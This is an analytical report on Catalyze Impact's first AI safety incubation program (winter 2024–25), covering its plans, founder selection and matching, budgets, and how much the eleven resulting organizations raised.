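# Catalyze Impact's AI safety incubation program, winter 2024–25

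## What the program was and when it ran

Catalyze Impact is a small nonprofit that helps people start organizations devoted to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. It is an incubator, a program that takes in people who want to found an organization, often before they have a partner or a settled plan, and offers them possible co-founders, advice, and introductions to funders. Accelerators usually start later, with an existing team. The two overlap in practice, and Catalyze's first program admitted at least one founder who was already working full-time on a company.

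The first program ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze Impact had extended the application deadline to 8 September 2024. Phase 1 ran online in November and December, and participants worked on joint projects to find out whether they wanted to found an organization together. At the end of the phase, each participant decided whether to commit to a co-founder, and Catalyze decided which pairs would continue. Phase 2 began in January at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a London office that AI safety groups share. The teams worked on their organizations there, with mentors available and a stipend for those who asked. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, a proposal round for donors and a pitch event for investors were to follow in early February. Catalyze Impact announced the eleven organizations in March 2025 in *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*.

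The "2024 pilot" and the "2025 round" are the same program, which began in 2024 and ended in 2025. In a September 2025 hiring post, Catalyze Impact listed only one completed program, which it called its pilot, with more than 200 applicants and 11 organizations, and it dated the next ones to 2026. It was using its record to recruit staff, so it is unlikely to have left out a second cohort.

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze Impact and runs it with a very small team. Bos had earlier led a nonprofit that organized TEDx events at Leiden University. Catalyze modeled its program on Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator where Bos had reached roughly the top 3 percent of more than 1,000 applicants. In 2023, Catalyze listed Kay Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád as Bos's colleagues on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects. Kozaronek had worked in business consulting and co-founded the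 research group Cadenza Labs, and Szórád had 15 years of experience in operations and management.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, gave the project a small grant and advised it unpaid. He also stated publicly that he had reservations, because Bos and Kozaronek had little experience founding or growing organizations and nobody on the core team had much experience with AI safety grantmaking. The team did not grow much afterwards. In September 2025, Catalyze was looking for its second and third hires, and it is unclear how many of the original three were still there.

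### The premise

In the 2023 plan, Catalyze argued that AI safety needed more employers because there were too few open research positions for the people able to fill them. Researchers who found no position worked alone or left for other fields, and senior people with a mortgage and a family were unlikely to switch fields for the insecurity of independent research. Existing organizations were growing too slowly to absorb them, partly because growth is hard and partly because it is not always right for the organization. At MATS, Kidd had seen that many researchers wanted to found organizations, but most lacked the business experience and knew few suitable co-founders, and an incubator could supply both.

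By September 2025 Catalyze was describing the shortage differently, writing that funding existed but the field lacked talented founders. This is compatible with a shortage of jobs, but it changes how the program should be judged. If jobs are scarce, the program's organizations need to go on to hire researchers, whereas a program meant to address a shortage of founders has to find people who would otherwise have founded nothing, and can succeed even if it creates hardly any jobs.

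Others in the field share the premise. *Resources for Starting and Growing an AI Safety Org* (2026), published by the resource directory AISafety.com, says that a lack of organizations seems to hold AI safety back at least in part. *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), an advertisement for a salaried post for founders at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, similarly says that there is more important work than there are organizations to do it. These views are not entirely independent, because everyone cited here offers programs or resources to founders, and AISafety.com built its page for founders largely at Kidd's suggestion. They are also based on what their proponents have seen of the field, not on a count of vacancies and candidates.

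When Catalyze Impact invited expressions of interest on the forum LessWrong, a commenter whom Catalyze addressed as Joe questioned the pitch. Joe agreed that a great world would have many more AI safety organizations, but thought that starting many new ones would only maybe improve this world, and that an incubator's intervention would only maybe improve it. Joe argued that the impact of organizations can differ by a couple of orders of magnitude, and that some do harm. Joe also argued that the organizations that are easiest to start tend to work on whatever is already popular, because funding, available jobs and common skills all pull founders that way. If an incubator made every kind of organization easier to start, founders would still choose the easiest ones.

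Joe advised putting extra effort into founders whose ideas are hard to explain, and preferring a great organization built slowly to a mediocre one built fast. A program that lasts about three months and leads up to a pitch to funders encourages the opposite, since ideas that are hard to explain are also hard to pitch. Joe still thought the program was a good idea, and Catalyze promised to take his points into account.

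Another commenter on the same page raised a worse possibility, that the leading AI companies had themselves begun as attempts to found safety organizations. A third disagreed, saying that Anthropic set out from the start to build frontier models and that DeepMind was never a safety organization in that sense. Without arguing about the history, Catalyze proposed to choose participants who cared strongly about impact, help them write charters that would make it legally harder to drift from their purpose, and help them vet investors and board members.

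Ronak Mehta, a graduate of the program who later co-founded Coordinal Research and closed it in 2026, has also expressed doubt. In May of that year, Mehta wrote of being "bearish on starting organizations right now", given the state of funding. In July, GovAI said more money was available for ambitious projects than ever before. Both may be right, if the money goes to a kind of project that most new founders cannot yet offer.

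### The 2023 plan and the program that ran

Catalyze originally planned a larger program with an earlier start. It gave the start date as the first quarter of 2024 on Manifund and the second quarter on LessWrong. By the middle of 2024 it had raised about $130,000, a fraction of what the original plan required, and Bos announced an "adjusted version" that would probably start around August. Catalyze still had to finish a hiring round before opening applications. The program began in November.

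Catalyze used the delay for small trials. It ran a one-week design sprint with a new organization that evaluates AI models, advised several other founders, and collected about 130 expressions of interest. It also held a dinner for about 25 people interested in founding and a question session for about 40. Kidd had recommended testing the quality of founders and the interest of funders before investing in a large program.

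| | The 2023 plan | The winter program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First quarter of 2024 | November 2024 |
| Length | 3 months | November to February; exact first and last days not known |
| Online part | 1 month | November and December |
| London part | 2 months | From January; exact length not known |
| Participants | Up to 20 | Not known; 16 founders named in March 2025 |
| Teaching | Lectures and workshops, with assignments | Joint projects, office hours, help on request; lectures not known |
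| Field | Technical research only | Call for technical research; the eleven organizations range wider |

The split between online and in-person time changed most. The plan had one month online and two in London, but the call for applications had two months online and only January in London. In 2023 Catalyze had listed moving online as one way to save money if fundraising fell short, and had warned that it would mean a weaker test of whether co-founders fit, less efficient work together, and fewer contacts in the London AI safety community. Catalyze has not said why it changed the split, but money is the likely reason.

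The plan was to spend the first month on teaching, with lectures by guest speakers and workshops on topics such as managing research, raising funds and hiring researchers. Participants would also do assignments to develop their proposals and learn whether they worked well together. The joint projects of Phase 1 served the same two purposes, but the description of the program no longer mentioned lectures. Some instruction evidently remained. Francesca Gomez, a co-founder of Wiser Human, one of the eleven organizations, recalled weekly sessions with the team and its mentors, and Mehta valued the time set aside for learning how to build an organization. None of these accounts includes a curriculum.

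The number of participants is also missing, which matters more because without it nobody can work out what share of them ended up with an organization. The March presentation names 16 founders across the eleven organizations, but that count leaves out anyone who took part and founded nothing, and it may include co-founders who never attended.

Catalyze's 2024 call asked for technical research organizations, as it had in 2023, but the organizations it presented in March covered a wider range. Most fit that description, but More Light protects insiders at AI companies who report wrongdoing, and the AI Leadership Collective planned fellowships for employees of such companies. TamperSec was developing a secure enclosure for AI hardware, and its founder had worked on it full-time since September 2024, before Phase 1 began. Netholabs records the brains of mice, as a step towards emulating whole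 brains in software. The program was open to businesses as well as nonprofits, and three of the eleven organizations had chosen a for-profit form. Catalyze has not explained whether it relaxed the call's focus on technical research when it chose participants or whether the participants moved beyond it during the program.

Catalyze had also written on LessWrong about a third phase of continued coaching and fundraising help after London. It is hard to tell how much of this took place, though Gomez wrote after the cohort had ended about a continuing flow of expertise.

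### After February 2025

Catalyze's next public step was a September 2025 post advertising two jobs, one running the programs and the other finding and selecting founders, both ideally starting in early November. It planned to run several programs a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. It strongly preferred staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, planned to have a US office by the end of 2025 and expected to sponsor US visas from 2026. Staff could work from London or remotely if they traveled for six weeks to three months a year.

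This was a shift away from London, the city Catalyze had designed its pilot around. In 2023, it had intended the program to integrate participants into London's AI safety community. The cohort itself was less tied to the city. In March 2025, four of the eleven organizations listed a base in London and four listed one in the Bay Area, with More Light counted in both. TamperSec, then in Germany, also expected to move to the Bay Area.

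By spring 2026 the offer had changed again, at least as Catalyze described it. On its program page from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, Catalyze said it had incubated about 15 organizations and described its current work as "highly customized" support for individual founders: help choosing a problem, introductions to co-founders and mentors, a stipend, and access to its funding network. Founders could also join private question sessions with people such as Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI. The page had a contact form instead of an application deadline.

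The four or so additional organizations may have come through this individual support, or Catalyze may have begun to count founders it had advised outside the pilot. It did not break the number down, so claims about the 15, including how much money they have raised, do not show the results of the eleven alone. It is also unclear whether any of the cohorts planned for 2026 took place.

In October 2026, LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, still included Catalyze as an active incubator that accepts people who do not yet have an idea. In 2023, Kidd had seen nobody else preparing to build an incubator for AI safety organizations. The 2026 list also includes the Constellation Incubator, which accepts people without an idea too, the Seldon Accelerator, and a course by the training organization BlueDot whose graduates can apply for funding or a week of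 incubation. GovAI's position for founders, which opened in July 2026, comes with a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders.

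## How founders were chosen and matched

Catalyze's published criteria were more about the applicants than the organizations they had in mind. In its 2024 call for applications, Catalyze asked for highly committed self-starters with "a lot of grit" who wanted to contribute to AI safety and saw preventing severe harm from AI as a priority. Applicants also needed a "scout mindset", a willingness to look for new arguments and change course when the arguments are good. They had to bring a preliminary plan for an AI safety research organization or be willing to work with someone who had one.

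Ideally, applicants also fitted one of three profiles. Technical applicants had experience in research or engineering and a good understanding of AI safety, for example from completing MATS. Operational generalists had founded organizations before, or knew how to handle things like finance, contracts and staff. They needed only a reasonable understanding of AI safety, about as much as a BlueDot fundamentals course provides. All-rounders had a mix of both skill sets. Catalyze encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified.

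These criteria differ from the 2023 plan. Catalyze Impact had wanted each technical participant to arrive with a promising research proposal, but by 2024 they could apply without one. It had wanted generalists to have about two years of project management experience and ideally to have built a successful company, but had not listed any knowledge of AI safety. By 2024 they needed some. Catalyze had also wanted everyone to be "easy to work with", which is missing from the 2024 list. Applicants can hardly judge this about themselves, and joint projects are a better test of it.

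Catalyze dropped the need for a proposal, which let in people who were ready to found something but did not yet know what. Ronak Mehta seems to have been one of them. In an account of winding down Coordinal Research, Mehta recalled building a weighted factor model for the application, which scores options on criteria of differing importance. The model was rough, but it pointed to automating AI safety research, which Mehta had not really considered before and then pursued for more than a year. Mehta did not say whether Catalyze asked every applicant for such a model. The exercise is useful for an incubator that accepts people without a plan, because it shows how applicants reason about a choice they will soon have to make.

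### The expert panel

Under the 2023 plan, Catalyze would have picked out promising applications and then had a panel of outside experts with diverse opinions help judge the research proposals. The criteria were a clear path to impact, the ability to scale, and how promising the panel found the proposal. The last criterion was the panel's overall opinion, so a lot would have depended on who sat on it. Catalyze described the panel as its protection against choosing the wrong proposals. Ryan Kidd also recommended adding an adviser with substantial experience of AI safety grantmaking to help with selection.

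There is no evidence that Catalyze used the panel. In mid-2024 it listed its preparations, including a selection pipeline, headhunting and advisers for the participants, but no panel. It did not mention one in its 2024 call or its 2025 closing report either. In a September 2025 hiring post about future programs, it gave interviews and final admission decisions to its own staff. It may still have asked experts informally. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human wrote on Manifund that "Ryan", presumably Kidd, had come across the project while advising on the incubator, but she did not say that he had helped select anyone.

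If there was no panel, a small team with little grantmaking experience probably made the choices alone. Joe, the commenter who had questioned the pitch on LessWrong, had warned about something like this under Catalyze Impact's 2023 post. Joe argued that there is almost no direct feedback on the most important kinds of progress in AI safety, so an incubator has to rely on proxies, indirect signs that an organization will do good. Several proxies invented by one person all reflect that person's idea of what matters, so the selection still has a single point of failure. Experts who disagree with each other would have helped with that.

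However, Joe might not have liked the panel's tests. He thought it harmful to expect new organizations to have a concrete path to impact within a few months, because this selects against neglected ideas. A panel looking for a clear path to impact would have reinforced that expectation. Catalyze partly relaxed it by accepting people with only a preliminary plan, or none, but this also left it with less information for judging what an organization would eventually do. This makes the scout mindset more important, since Joe had observed that organizations seldom change direction radically unless they were open to it from the start.

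### Joint projects and the decision before Phase 2

In 2023, Catalyze thought it fairly likely that a significant portion of its organizations would fail to have a big impact, and the first reason it gave was a poor fit between co-founders. It planned to choose people with complementary skills and to keep the cohort fairly large. It expected a smaller percentage of participants to find a partner in a cohort of 16 than in one of 20, because everyone would have fewer people to choose from.

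Catalyze tested participants mainly through joint projects in Phase 1, but it has not published how many each person did or how long they lasted. Working together for a few weeks can show whether two people divide tasks well and disagree productively. It is less likely to show how their partnership will hold up when money runs short or they want to take the organization in different directions.

Both the founders and Catalyze Impact had to approve a match before the pair could enter Phase 2. Two people may be reluctant to give up a plan after spending weeks on it, and an outsider can more easily notice that they lack an important skill or avoid a disagreement. But the founders knew themselves better than Catalyze did, so requiring both judgments made sense. Catalyze has not published how it judged the pairs or how many it turned down. Founders were to keep "stress-testing" their fit in London.

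The rule cannot have worked exactly as described, because seven of the eleven organizations presented in March 2025 had a single founder. Either Catalyze let some people into Phase 2 alone, or some pairs broke up in London. Mehta, for example, had started working with someone during the program, but they split in London towards the end of January. Mehta then joined Jacques Thibodeau, another participant who wanted to automate safety research. Phase 1 was over by then, so they could not use it to test the new partnership. They may not have needed a co-founder to continue, since in March Catalyze presented each of them as the sole founder of a separate organization. Mehta's was Lyra Research, and Thibodeau's was a company that did not yet have a public name.

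Catalyze had promised to help form teams with both technical and entrepreneurial knowledge, but most of the pairs were people with similar backgrounds. Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek of Wiser Human had both worked in digital risk management, though both also had some technical training or experience. Mehta was a machine learning researcher and Thibodeau a former data scientist, and both had been through MATS. At least four of the seven single founders came from machine learning or AI safety research. One of them was Jai Dhyani of Luthien, which builds tools to control AI systems even if they act against their operators. Dhyani recalled starting the program with "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit", and finished it confident about getting started but without a co-founder. There may have been too few generalists to pair with the technical founders, or the technical founders may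 have preferred people who shared their research interests. Catalyze has not said how many participants fitted each profile.

Mehta's view of matching changed. In Catalyze's closing report, Mehta credited it with contributing directly to the founding of Coordinal Research. In 2026, after parting from Thibodeau and then from a later co-founder, Mehta wrote that "you need a cofounder" is partly a hedge for funders, and that it would have been better to split sooner both times or to go solo from the start. Mehta also described building the organization, doing the research and running the cloud infrastructure as three jobs, often done alone. So working alone had drawbacks too, and an incubator should probably make it easy to leave a bad match and not require participants to find a good one in order to stay.

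The 2026 program page preserved by Longterm Wiki mentions introductions to co-founders but no joint projects. Introductions take less work to organize and can happen at any time, but the founders then have to arrange their own trial of working together.

### Commitment to safety

Catalyze also worried that co-founders might lack ambition for AI safety, and it planned to select people who cared strongly about reducing the worst risks. Applicants can easily claim to care, so time already spent on the subject is better evidence. The 2024 call asked applicants of every profile to have some knowledge of AI safety, though someone can understand the subject well and still care more about building a successful company.

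A related risk is that an organization founded for safety ends up doing capabilities work, which is research that makes AI systems more powerful. Catalyze rated this as unlikely in 2023. When a commenter raised the risk that November, Catalyze pointed to selecting participants for their values and helping them with charters, legal structure, investors and board members. Another commenter proposed that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, to reduce founders' incentive to make it worth more. There is no sign that Catalyze adopted this proposal, and it would have had little effect on the nonprofits.

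These safeguards address the founders' motives and the form of the organization, but not well-meant projects whose results are also useful for capabilities. Kidd had advised Catalyze to weigh the trade-off between safety and capabilities for each project, and to find an adviser experienced in evaluating such dual-use research. Catalyze has not said whether it did either.

The question had practical importance for this cohort because Mehta and Thibodeau were both building AI agents to automate safety research, and such agents could also automate capabilities research. In their funding proposal for Coordinal Research, they planned to keep the core system private, give access only to vetted alignment researchers, and publish the research results but not the tools that produced them. They also planned to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.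 The proposal does not attribute these precautions to Catalyze.

The clearest example of a legal safeguard comes from aintelope, which studies whether brain-like mechanisms can make AI behave safely. In a progress report from early 2024, before the program began, aintelope included a shareholder resolution that binds the company to the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI from a 2017 conference. It also had a policy on handling information that could be dangerous if published. Catalyze has not published any charter it helped write.

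Some founders chose a legal form for their organizations only after the program ended. Mehta, tired of months of uncertainty, spent a day registering Coordinal as a Delaware corporation, and later wrote that companies in this field had to sacrifice much of their safety vision to attract strong funding. If that is right, founders face the strongest pressure to compromise on safety after an incubator has selected them, and help with investors and board members has to last longer than three months to be of much use.

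### How many founders found a partner

The program had more than 200 applicants and 16 named founders, or fewer than 8 named founders per 100 applicants. It produced about one organization for every 18 applicants. These figures are not admission rates, because the number of participants is not known.

Nine of the 16 founders were in teams, with three at Netholabs and two each at Wiser Human, aintelope and the AI Leadership Collective. The other seven were solo founders, although some had colleagues who were not listed as founders. After Mehta and Thibodeau teamed up, 11 of the 16 were in teams and the number of organizations fell from eleven to ten.

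Catalyze Impact's 2023 plan set a target that at least three in five participants would find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. For the 16 named founders, that means at least ten. The merger of two organizations raised the number of founders in teams from nine to 11, but this doesn't show that the program met its target, because founders in teams did not necessarily find their co-founders through the program.

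Mehta and Thibodeau met at the incubator, according to their funding proposal. The evidence is a little weaker for Gomez and Ben M'Barek of Wiser Human. In its undated *Expression of Interest* form, Wiser Human describes itself as founded at the incubator in January 2025, but does not say that the two met there. It is also unclear where the two founders of the AI Leadership Collective met.

Aintelope began in 2022, and its two founders named in March 2025 were Joel Pyykkö and Angie Normandale. Pyykkö had been a member since October 2022, but Normandale was not on the list of participants in Aintelope's early 2024 report. Pyykkö could have found a new co-founder for an existing project through the program, but Normandale could equally have joined earlier in 2024.

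Netholabs probably existed before the program. Its profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, *Netholabs Ltd*, lists its founding year as 2024 but gives no month. By March 2025 the company was already planning its third animal research facility, and it is unlikely that three people who met in November had set up the first two by then.

The result depends almost entirely on which teams count:

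| Teams assumed to have formed through the program | Founders in them | Share of the 16 named founders |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 11 | 69% |
| All except Netholabs | 8 | 50% |
| Coordinal Research and Wiser Human | 4 | 25% |
| Coordinal Research only | 2 | 12.5% |

The target was a share of all participants, including those who left without an organization, so the 16 are also the wrong group to measure it against. If there were 20 participants, as Catalyze had planned, even 11 founders in teams would be 55 percent. The share could also be higher than in the table, for example if only one of Netholabs's three founders attended, or if participants formed teams that the March announcement left out.

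The four-month condition is less of a problem. The program ended in February 2025, so the four months ran to the end of June, and Mehta and Thibodeau worked together until October. Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective also wrote of having a co-founder a few months after the program. The March announcement came too early to show whether the other teams lasted.

To test whether the program met the target, Catalyze would need to publish how many people started Phase 1, which of them were already working together, and who was still with a partner from the program at the end of June 2025. It could collect most of this with two questions at admission and one email four months after the program ended.

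## How the program and its organizations were funded

The program and the organizations it incubated were funded separately. Catalyze's 2023 budget included stipends for participants but no grants to their organizations. Founders had to raise seed funding, the first money a new organization raises before it has results to show, from donors and investors. Catalyze's role was to introduce them.

### The cost of running the program

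In 2023, Catalyze Impact put the cost of a three-month program for 20 participants at $635,000, or $31,750 each.

| Item | Budget | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' housing, two months in London | $149,000 | $7,450 |
| Participants' stipends, three months | $146,000 | $7,300 |
| Salaries for four full-time staff, eight months | $139,000 | $6,950 |
| Office and venue, two months | $41,000 | $2,050 |
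| Participants' travel | $24,000 | $1,200 |
| Staff travel and administration | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily lunches in London | $18,000 | $900 |
| Guest lecturers | $15,000 | $750 |
| 15 percent buffer | $83,000 | $4,150 |
| Total | $635,000 | $31,750 |

More than half of the money, $337,000, was for participants' housing, stipends, travel and lunches. Housing cost about $3,700 a month per person. The stipend was $2,400 a month, which Catalyze called quite low. Staff cost about $4,300 a month each, less than a participant's housing and stipend combined.

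Catalyze was prepared to run a reduced version of the program if it raised at least $260,000. It considered moving more of the program online, admitting fewer people, cutting the length to two months, or asking participants to pay for their own housing. It thought two months would leave founders little time to prepare for their first fundraising round, which might deter senior people, and that some participants could not afford housing in London on such a low stipend.

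By mid-2024, Catalyze had raised $130,000, half of this $260,000 minimum. Holding two months of the program online saved on housing. Catalyze also offered stipends on request (*AI safety incubation program applications open*), which probably cost less than giving them to everyone. Catalyze may have raised more before November, but the program's final cost is not public. A cost of $130,000 would be about $12,000 for each of the eleven organizations, and $260,000 would be about $24,000 each. These figures exclude the time of unpaid mentors and of founders who lived on their savings.

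### Who paid for the program

If the $130,000 was everything Catalyze had raised so far, it named the sources of only about a third of it. Lightspeed Grants, a grant program for AI safety and related causes, awarded it $30,000 in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), or SFF, which recommends grants for large donors to make, listed this grant alongside its own and named Jaan Tallinn as the donor. Catalyze received about $16,000 more through Manifund and spent most of it on salaries while it sought funding for the pilot. That leaves about $84,000 from donors it did not name.

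In 2023 Catalyze was applying to SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. It also planned to approach wealthy individuals and the UK government. Where possible, it wanted money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. The donors it named were already funding AI safety, so they did not fit this aim. Catalyze had rated as medium the risk that its budget would have done more good at another project or an existing organization. This risk is greater when the money comes from inside the field.

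New incubators can no longer apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which supports early projects.

### Ryan Kidd's grant

Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, probably gave nearly all of the money that came through Manifund. He was one of its regrantors, who choose how to give away other donors' money. Alexandra Bos had told him that Catalyze could run on about $5,000 a month, so he settled on $15,000 to cover three months. He expected a larger donor to decide within that time and worried that the Lightspeed money would run out first, so the grant was meant to keep the team going until then rather than to fund a program.

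Kidd thought that more organizations could make use of the researchers coming out of training programs such as MATS, evaluate and audit AI models, draw on government and commercial money, and try neglected research ideas. He knew Kay Kozaronek fairly well from MATS and liked his mix of technical interests and entrepreneurial personality.

Kidd was concerned about the team's inexperience, the risk of advancing capabilities, and whether there might not be enough strong researchers to found many viable organizations right away. He thought Gábor Szórád's business experience and the experience he and another adviser had in selecting applicants made up for some of the team's inexperience.

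Kidd declared several conflicts of interest besides his unpaid advisory role. Kozaronek had been through MATS, and Kidd expected many participants to be MATS alumni, whose achievements funders might use to judge MATS. Catalyze wanted to hold the program at LISA, which Kidd had co-founded. He sat on LISA's board but received no income from it. He said the grant reflected his personal views and was not an endorsement by MATS or LISA.

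These conflicts turned out to be real, since LISA hosted Phase 2 and at least three of the 16 founders (Ronak Mehta, Jacques Thibodeau and Jai Dhyani) had been through MATS. But Kidd also knew the team and the demand for an incubator through these ties, and a regrantor without them would have known less. Other donors could reasonably treat his grant as informed support, but not as an independent evaluation. On his Manifund profile, he lists start-up incubators like Catalyze among the things he wants to fund.

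### The 2025 SFF recommendation

In 2025, after the winter cohort finished, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $74,000 in general support for Catalyze. This included $40,000 that SFF had already awarded as a speculation grant, an advance it can make before a round is complete. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders evaluated applications for Tallinn, six on a Main Track and three each on a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. They estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each recommender.

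All $74,000 came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track recommended nothing for Catalyze, and neither did a simulated recommender that averaged the estimates of all twelve recommenders. So at least one person on the Freedom Track wanted to fund Catalyze, but the group as a whole did not. SFF's process is meant to allow this, since it generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Readers can infer little about the reason for the grant from the track's name, because recommenders often evaluated applications outside their own track.

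The Main Track did recommend funding for similar programs: $289,000 for MATS and $53,000 for Seldon Labs, presumably the organization behind the Seldon Accelerator.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was one of the three Freedom Track recommenders and later gave his opinion of Catalyze in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He asked why the field needed more programs to bring in talent when so many good organizations already needed money. He was not convinced that it needed more organizations either, but he was more receptive to an incubator because a new organization that becomes fundable can attract further money.

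Mowshowitz also wondered whether this was the right team, calling the application "solid all around" but finding nothing in particular that set the team apart. Mowshowitz cited a track record of Timaeus and Carma, neither of which was among the eleven organizations. Timaeus already existed in 2023, when its chief operating officer sat on Catalyze's board. Mowshowitz listed Catalyze with "low" confidence, which is still a positive assessment in that post because most organizations were left off the list.

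Mowshowitz had chosen to give talent programs low priority in the 2025 round, so the support for Catalyze may well have come from Nell Watson or the track's third recommender, who is anonymous.

Mowshowitz saw a clear shortage of leaders and managers. An incubator could help, but only if it found people who can run organizations, and many of the winter program's founders were researchers.

In 2026, EA Funds took a more favorable view of new organizations. It started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thought the field had too few organizations to use it. Mowshowitz had also considered the possibility of more funding, since employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to have more to give. The disagreement is partly about timing. New organizations compete with existing ones while money is short, but they take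 time to build, so waiting until the money arrives may be too late.

The SFF money would not have paid for Catalyze Impact's planned expansion. In September 2025, Catalyze advertised two jobs at about $75,000 to $150,000 a year each, or $150,000 to $300,000 together. It must have had other money by then, or expected to get it.

### The Seed Funding Circle and the Investor Network

Catalyze had planned since 2023 to form a group of donors for its founders and was still looking for members in mid-2024. By the time of the winter program, there were two groups. The Seed Funding Circle was for people and organizations able to donate at least $15,000 a year to new nonprofits. The Investor Network was for those able to invest at least $20,000 a year, either as venture capitalists or as angel investors, who invest their own money in young companies.

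Catalyze Impact described how a round would work:

1. Donors and investors expressed interest in joining. For the first round after the program, in early February 2025, Catalyze recommended doing so by 10 January, in time for coordination and networking beforehand.
2. Catalyze presented three to six nonprofit proposals to the circle, most of them from its own program. Companies pitched to the investors at a separate event, and had typically not received investment before.
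3. Circle members either chose what to fund themselves or deferred to independent regrantors with expertise in AI safety.
4. Members gave as much as they wanted, or nothing. Catalyze thought that about $50,000 to $300,000 could launch a new organization.

Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year, each taking members two to ten hours. That is little time to judge several organizations with no results, so the option to defer to a regrantor was probably important. This option also meant that a few experts, possibly the same ones who advised other funders, could strongly influence where the money went.

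Admission to the program did not guarantee a grant, or even a place in the funding round. Eight of the eleven organizations were nonprofits or leaning toward becoming nonprofits when Catalyze presented them in March, so a round of six proposals could not have included them all. The February round also focused on technical organizations, so it was a poor fit for More Light and the AI Leadership Collective. The minimum donation capacity was low compared with what an organization needed. Four donors giving $15,000 each could fund a $50,000 grant, but a $300,000 grant would take twenty, so in practice the circle needed a few much larger donors.

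### What the organizations sought

In March 2025, Catalyze Impact published how much additional funding each organization wanted.

| Organization | Sum sought | Purpose or period |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | Research staff and experiments |
| Thibodeau's unnamed company | $400,000 | Three technical co-founders and start-up costs |
| TamperSec | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 | Engineering, plus a separate transparency project |
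| Netholabs | No sum given | Investors for its next round |
| More Light | About $700,000 | First year |
| Lyra Research | $100,000 | Six months |
| Luthien | $500,000 | Engineers and a project manager |
| Live Theory | $100,000–500,000 | About four full-time staff |
| Anchor Research | $50,000–200,000 | Researchers and experiments |
| Aintelope | 475,000, currency not given | One year |
| AI Leadership Collective | $264,000, or $532,000 | Six months, or a full year |

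The eight organizations that were nonprofits or leaning toward nonprofit status wanted a total of about $2.6 million to $3.4 million, assuming aintelope's figure was in dollars. Three to six grants of the size Catalyze had in mind would have totaled $150,000 to $1.8 million, well short of that amount even at the top of the range. However, the organizations were stating what they could use, not what they needed to survive, and several said they could start with less.

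TamperSec already had support from SFF, the talent program Impact Academy and a program run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. Thibodeau had received $88,000 from Tallinn through Lightspeed in 2023 for alignment research.

### What they raised

Catalyze Impact stated in its closing report on Manifund how much three organizations had raised through the circle. One was Coordinal Research, formed by the merger of Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company.

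| Organization | Sought in March 2025 | Later reported from the circle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 | 38% |
| Coordinal Research | $500,000, as two projects | $110,000 | 22% |
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | $15,000 | 4% |
| Total | $1.4 million | About $315,000 | 22.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Coordinal Research because its founders had been planning to build similar systems separately and may have needed less money together. Thibodeau had also been open to investment, which a circle of donors does not provide. Wiser Human's $15,000 was well below the $50,000 that Catalyze had given as the low end of the cost of launching an organization, but Francesca Gomez said the program had helped Wiser Human produce materials for larger grant applications.

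Luthien's sum almost certainly includes a grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. In *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, an appeal for donations on Manifund, Dhyani listed a one-time seed grant of $150,000 from the fund. In another version of the appeal, Dhyani put Luthien's total fundraising over the previous twelve months at about $187,000, with the rest beyond the grant coming from individuals who gave about $5,000 to $20,000 each. Catalyze credited "nearly" $190,000 to the circle, so a separate $150,000 grant would have brought the total far above $187,000.

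The sum probably also includes a donation by Kidd. An earlier version of the appeal on Manifund showed a total of about $160,000 and an offer of $20,000. In the comments, Austin Chen of Manifund asked why Kidd had made his grant. The fund and Kidd may both have given through the circle, which was open to organizations and worked with regrantors. Or Catalyze may have credited the circle with everything Luthien had raised. Excluding the $150,000, the three organizations raised about $165,000, or 12 percent of what they had sought.

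Luthien later received a speculation grant of $30,000 from SFF, although it is not on SFF's published list of final recommendations. Dhyani's transactions on Manifund also show later donations to Luthien of $25,000 and $125,000. These may include the SFF money, which Manifund had agreed to receive on Luthien's behalf if necessary. Depending on whether they do, Luthien raised roughly $337,000 to $367,000 in total, or about 70 percent of what it had wanted in March 2025, though it took longer to raise.

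When he closed the project, Dhyani listed about $164,000 of spending, 87 percent of it on salaries and other staff costs. The nonprofit nearly stopped spending while he and a co-founder tried an investor-funded for-profit version. His next project, Separatrix, has received about $205,000 in donations through Manifund.

Live Theory did better with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) than Catalyze did. The fund recommended $128,000 for it, $69,000 from the Main Track and $59,000 from the Freedom Track. Of this, $70,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if Live Theory raised the same amount from other donors by 31 December 2025. The other $58,000 was unmatched and included a $30,000 speculation grant. Raising the full $70,000 would have brought Live Theory's total to $198,000, but it is not known whether it did so.

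Cecilia Callas said that her AI safety communications project had secured seed funding within a few months of the program, but did not say how much.

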